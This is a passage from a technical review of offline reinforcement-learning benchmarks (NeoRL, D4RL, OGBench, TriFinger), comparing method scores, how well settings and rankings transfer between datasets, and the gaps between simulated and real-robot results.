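NeoRL provides datasets from D4RL's three simulated running robots, a simulated industrial plant modelled on turbines and chemical reactors, a stock-trading simulator with 30 shares, and a simulator that controls hot- and chilled-water storage in buildings. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy and saved weaker versions from earlier in training, at about 25%, 50% and 75% of the expert's return. Most datasets come in sizes of 99, 999 and 9,999 episodes, with a separate test set a tenth as large.

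Their baseline is stricter than D4RL's because it removes the noise that is often added when behaviour is recorded. That noise lowers the return, and a company would compare a new controller with the one it already runs, which has no added noise. On the best of the three Hopper data levels, the noisy recordings average 1,551 and the same policies without noise average 2,294. A method that scored 2,000 would beat the recordings but do worse than the controller the company already has.

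Qin and colleagues ran six offline methods on 51 tasks and kept the settings that scored best in the simulator. In 153 of the 306 comparisons, the offline method failed to beat behavior cloning. CQL was the only method significantly better than cloning, and MOPO was significantly worse. Part of CQL's lead may come from its longer hyperparameter search.

They also checked whether fitted Q evaluation could choose among the trained policies. On nine Walker2d datasets, its rankings had an average rank correlation of about zero with the true ones. On a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, its top-rated policy averaged 0.09, while a random pick would have averaged 0.43. The encouraging result that Paine and colleagues reported in 2020 did not carry over to these datasets.

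Chen and colleagues report both suites for the same methods on the same three robots:

| Method | D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| MOBILE with VIPO's model | 83.6 | 73.3 |
| MOBILE | 80.0 | 60.7 |
| MOPO | 70.3 | 28.5 |
| CQL | 61.6 | 56.1 |

MOPO drops from well above CQL to far below it, although the robots are the same. The other three methods keep their order. Most of MOPO's drop is on Hopper, where it averages 6, while it still averages 56 on HalfCheetah. Qin and colleagues suspect that narrow data from good policies bias MOPO's learned model.

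On NeoRL's running robots, MOBILE beats TD3+BC by 60.7 to 54.5. NeoRL's successor, NeoRL-2, adds long delays and outside disturbances in tasks modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports that TD3+BC, a simple method from 2021, is the strongest baseline on NeoRL-2, ahead of MOBILE, CQL and four others.

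Later papers have used the part of NeoRL that most resembles D4RL. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) follows earlier work in testing only the three running robots, with 1,000 episodes each, and Chen and colleagues use the same robots. These papers leave out the plant, share trading and building tasks, much as papers using D4RL came to leave out Flow and CARLA. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) compares against three more methods on D4RL than on NeoRL, because those three had no published NeoRL scores and finding good settings for them would have taken too much computing time. The search would have been needed because settings tuned on D4RL can't be assumed to work on NeoRL.

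### Which settings and rankings transfer

Omi and colleagues used their 160,000 training runs to measure how well settings transfer between datasets. For each algorithm, they took the best tenth of runs on each dataset that wasn't held out, then computed the median of each numerical setting and the most common choice for each of the others. They ran that one configuration on the held-out data. They did this for six algorithms, including CQL, IQL and ReBRAC, on 25 held-out datasets.

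| Settings | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Library defaults | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Median of good settings elsewhere | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Tuned on the dataset itself | 0.93 | 0.27 |

A score of 1 is the average return of the recordings. The borrowed settings achieve about half of the gain from full tuning, without any trials on the new dataset. The other half is a fair estimate of how much of a tuned score depends on access to the test environment. That dependence may be greater for a user with an unusual problem, because a held-out maze was probably similar to some of the mazes used to choose the settings.

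In this experiment, the default settings that come with software libraries were often no better than random guesses. Omi and colleagues worked out which values of each setting the good runs on a dataset had used. Depending on the algorithm, borrowed values fell in that region 61% to 83% of the time, library defaults 33% to 63%, and values picked at random from the search range 52% to 63%.

Rankings transfer less well than settings. Omi and colleagues sorted their 57 continuous-control datasets by who or what had made the recordings, and compared the order of the ten algorithms between groups. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, averaged about 0.17. Random groups of the same sizes agreed better, at about 0.26. Different algorithms led on different sources:

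| Source of the recordings | Datasets | Leading algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 32 | IQL |
| Scripts and planners | 8 | BCQ |
| People | 7 | ACT |
| A planner steering a trained policy | 6 | ACT |
| Cloned policies | 4 | Decision Transformer |

Four of the groups are small, so the individual winners are uncertain. The low agreement still matters for both suites. D4RL's most popular datasets come from reinforcement-learning agents and OGBench's arm data come from scripts, so neither is a good guide to which methods work on data recorded from people.

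Omi and colleagues also found that the three algorithms with the best average across other families of environments included the best of the ten algorithms for 47% of datasets in a new family, compared with 30% for three picked at random. They then trained a model to choose three algorithms from a description of the dataset, and its choices included the best one 63% of the time. The most useful facts in the description were the source of the recordings and the length of the episodes.

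### Real robots

Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, tested offline methods on TriFinger, a physical robot with three arms around a small arena that contains a cube. Each arm has three joints. In the Push task, the robot must slide the cube to within 2 cm of a target. In the Lift task, it must pick the cube up and hold it at a target position, within 22 degrees of a target orientation.

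"Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware" uses data recorded by policies that were trained online in a simulator with varying friction, noise and other physical properties. These policies recorded data on six real robots and in simulation. Each real-robot dataset holds 16 hours of data for the Push task or 20 hours for the Lift task. Each task has one dataset from the expert policy alone and another in which half the episodes come from a weaker, noisier policy. The paper trains every method on real data and tests it on the real robots, then does the same with simulated data in simulation, to show how well results in simulation predict results on real robots.

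The table gives success rates in percent. "Recorded" is the success rate of the recordings. CRR and AWAC are forms of cloning that give more weight to actions a critic rates highly. The Lift rows use settings tuned on one simulated Lift dataset.

| Task and data | Recorded | Cloning | CRR | AWAC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, expert, simulated | 95 | 83 | 94 | 92 | 88 | 3 |
| Push, expert, real | 92 | 74 | 87 | 80 | 75 | 54 |
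| Push, half weak, simulated | 53 | 53 | 88 | 83 | 66 | 17 |
| Push, half weak, real | 51 | 48 | 84 | 69 | 68 | 14 |
| Lift, expert, simulated | 87 | 80 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 1 |
| Lift, expert, real | 66 | 28 | 54 | 31 | 48 | 0 |
| Lift, half weak, simulated | 50 | 47 | 69 | 54 | 64 | 0 |
| Lift, half weak, real | 40 | 9 | 29 | 12 | 15 | 0 |

For pushing, results in simulation predict results on the real robot well. The five methods rank in the same order on simulated and real expert data, and the best four score 7 to 13 points lower on the real data. When half the data are weak, the three weighted methods score higher than both cloning and the recordings, in simulation and on the robot.

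For lifting, by contrast, the simulated task is too easy to show differences that matter on the real robot. The four methods that work at all succeed 80% to 84% of the time on simulated expert data. On the real robot they range from 28% to 54%, and CRR succeeds almost twice as often as cloning. When half of the real data is weak, no method comes close to the recordings' 40% success rate. Discarding the weak half helps every method that works at all, with CRR, for example, rising from 29% to 37%.

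To find the cause of the gap, Gürtler and colleagues raised the noise in the simulator to twice the level measured on the robot, but scores fell only slowly. Delays were already included, so they suspect the gap comes from the soft fingertips, complicated contacts and bending of the arms, which the simulator models poorly. The policies scored about the same on a robot that wasn't used to record the data as on the others, so they weren't fitted to particular machines.

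Settings tuned in simulation partly carried over to the real robot. On average across four real Lift datasets, they raised IQL from 14% with library defaults to 24%, and AWAC from 10% to 20%. CRR, the best method, gained only 2 points.

CQL had the best scores on many of D4RL's tasks in 2020, but it never got above 1% on the Lift task, despite a search for better settings.

Results on OGBench's arm tasks may not carry over to robots that learn from people. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) lists several odd effects that robotics researchers report with human demonstrations. A policy that picks one action at a time can fail completely where one that commits to a short sequence succeeds, training past the point of overfitting often helps, and networks need to be much larger than on synthetic data. Park, who also led the work on OGBench, and Levine report that OGBench's arm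 data don't reproduce all of these effects consistently. For example, the performance gap between single-action and sequence policies is often smaller there than in real data.

Park and Levine think the scripts are the cause. Human demonstrations stay close to a narrow path, depend on what the person did a moment ago, and vary in strategy. Scripts like OGBench's get their variety mostly from random noise, and their actions either pile up at the limits of the allowed range or spread too evenly over it. Park and Levine wrote new scripts that imitate the human pattern and released them as OCBench, a benchmark with 28 arm tasks. On two of these tasks, cloning policies that chose one action at a time almost always failed, even with unlimited new data, while policies that chose 25 actions at a time worked.

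These experiments are simulated and cover only cloning. But FQL, ReBRAC and most other methods in the OGBench tables choose one action at a time, and on data like this they might fail for reasons that OGBench doesn't test. The result also fits Omi and colleagues' finding that ACT, which predicts sequences of actions, did best on human recordings.

### Fresh copies of the tasks

Rerunning methods on a new copy of the same task can test whether their scores came from luck or over-adaptation, but this has only partly been done. Some methods, especially CQL, scored much lower when rerun on Minari's rebuilt D4RL data than in their published results. But the rebuilt tasks differ from the originals, and neither Omi and colleagues nor Younis and colleagues ran the same code on the old data, so a drop could come from a weakness in the method or from a change in the task.

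OGBench would allow a cleaner test because its scripts and commands are public. Anyone can record a new version of the two-block dataset, at the original size with a different random seed, and run published methods on it without changing their settings. Nobody seems to have done this for the usual tasks. The new recordings in papers are larger than the originals, which changes the task. Running two methods on the ten default tasks with eight seeds would take only 160 runs, or roughly 320 to 800 hours on one graphics card.

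Park and Levine tested behavioral cloning on OGBench with four independently drawn datasets for each setting. They found that a larger dataset from the same data-collection script sometimes gave slightly worse policies than a smaller one. Earlier researchers had seen this with real data and attributed it to differences between the datasets, but the independent draws rule out that explanation.

### What neither suite covers

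Neither D4RL nor OGBench has tasks with large discrete action spaces. In almost every task, an action is a short list of numbers, such as torques, whereas a shop that recommends products chooses one item from a catalogue that may hold millions. The cloning terms in FQL, TD3+BC and ReBRAC measure the distance between two actions, and Park and colleagues count FQL's use of that distance as an advantage. The distance between two catalogue numbers has no useful meaning, so using these methods to recommend products would first require a measure of similarity between products, which a score on cube-double doesn't help anyone design.

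Both suites also lack medical records. Doctors act on things they see but don't write down, so a treatment can look harmful in the records because the sickest patients received it. In D4RL, only the driving tasks came close to this problem, and researchers soon stopped using them. Medicine also has no simulator like those used to compute final scores in both suites. NeoRL-2's healthcare tasks are simulated too.

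People produced very little of the data in either benchmark. OGBench has no human recordings, and D4RL has only small sets of them for Adroit and the kitchen. The datasets are also unusually large. OGBench's largest releases hold a billion steps, while Qin and colleagues point out that most industrial users have little data and that huge logs are typical of large online services.

The benchmarks also lack most kinds of randomness. OGBench has its teleporters and the drifting materials of Powderworld, but the physics elsewhere is predictable. On a real robot, according to Gürtler and colleagues, camera readings arrive 100 to 200 milliseconds late, batteries weaken, motors warm up, parts wear and dust gathers on the sensors. Several of these change slowly over weeks, so a robot may behave slightly differently from when its training data was recorded a month earlier.

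### The case for simulated benchmarks

Defenders of simulated suites can argue that a benchmark need not resemble its applications, and that controlled tests have produced methods that people later used widely. Some evidence supports this, though broad findings have carried over better than the rankings of particular methods. D4RL's early results suggested that methods with a critic tie with cloning on expert data and do better on data of mixed quality. The same pattern appeared when the real TriFinger robot pushed a cube: CRR reached 84% on half-weak data and cloning 48%. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) reports the pattern for data pooled from robots with different bodies. IQL and cloning both score about 63 on the expert data for walking forward, and IQL leads by 54.6 to 49.7 on the corresponding data that include the expert's learning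 phase.

The claim about wide use is weaker. Park and Levine describe large robot systems as relying mainly on behavioral cloning, and the popular versions use flow or diffusion policies that output sequences of actions. Those ideas came largely from robotics and image generation, and offline methods such as FQL and QC later brought them to OGBench.

The rarity of offline reinforcement learning in large robot models doesn't show that it fails on robots. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* attributes this rarity to the difficulty of learning from recordings without labels. A company that pays people for good demonstrations also has the kind of data on which cloning already does well. Adoption depends on too many other things to be a good test of a benchmark.

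A better test is whether the methods that lead on a benchmark also lead on real robots. This held well for pushing on TriFinger but poorly for lifting. The newest method in that comparison is IQL, from 2021, so we can't tell from it whether the gains on OGBench since 2025 would carry over to real robots. Gürtler and colleagues set up their robots so that outside researchers could submit a policy and have it run remotely. Training FQL and a retuned ReBRAC on the real Lift data and submitting the resulting policies would test this directly.
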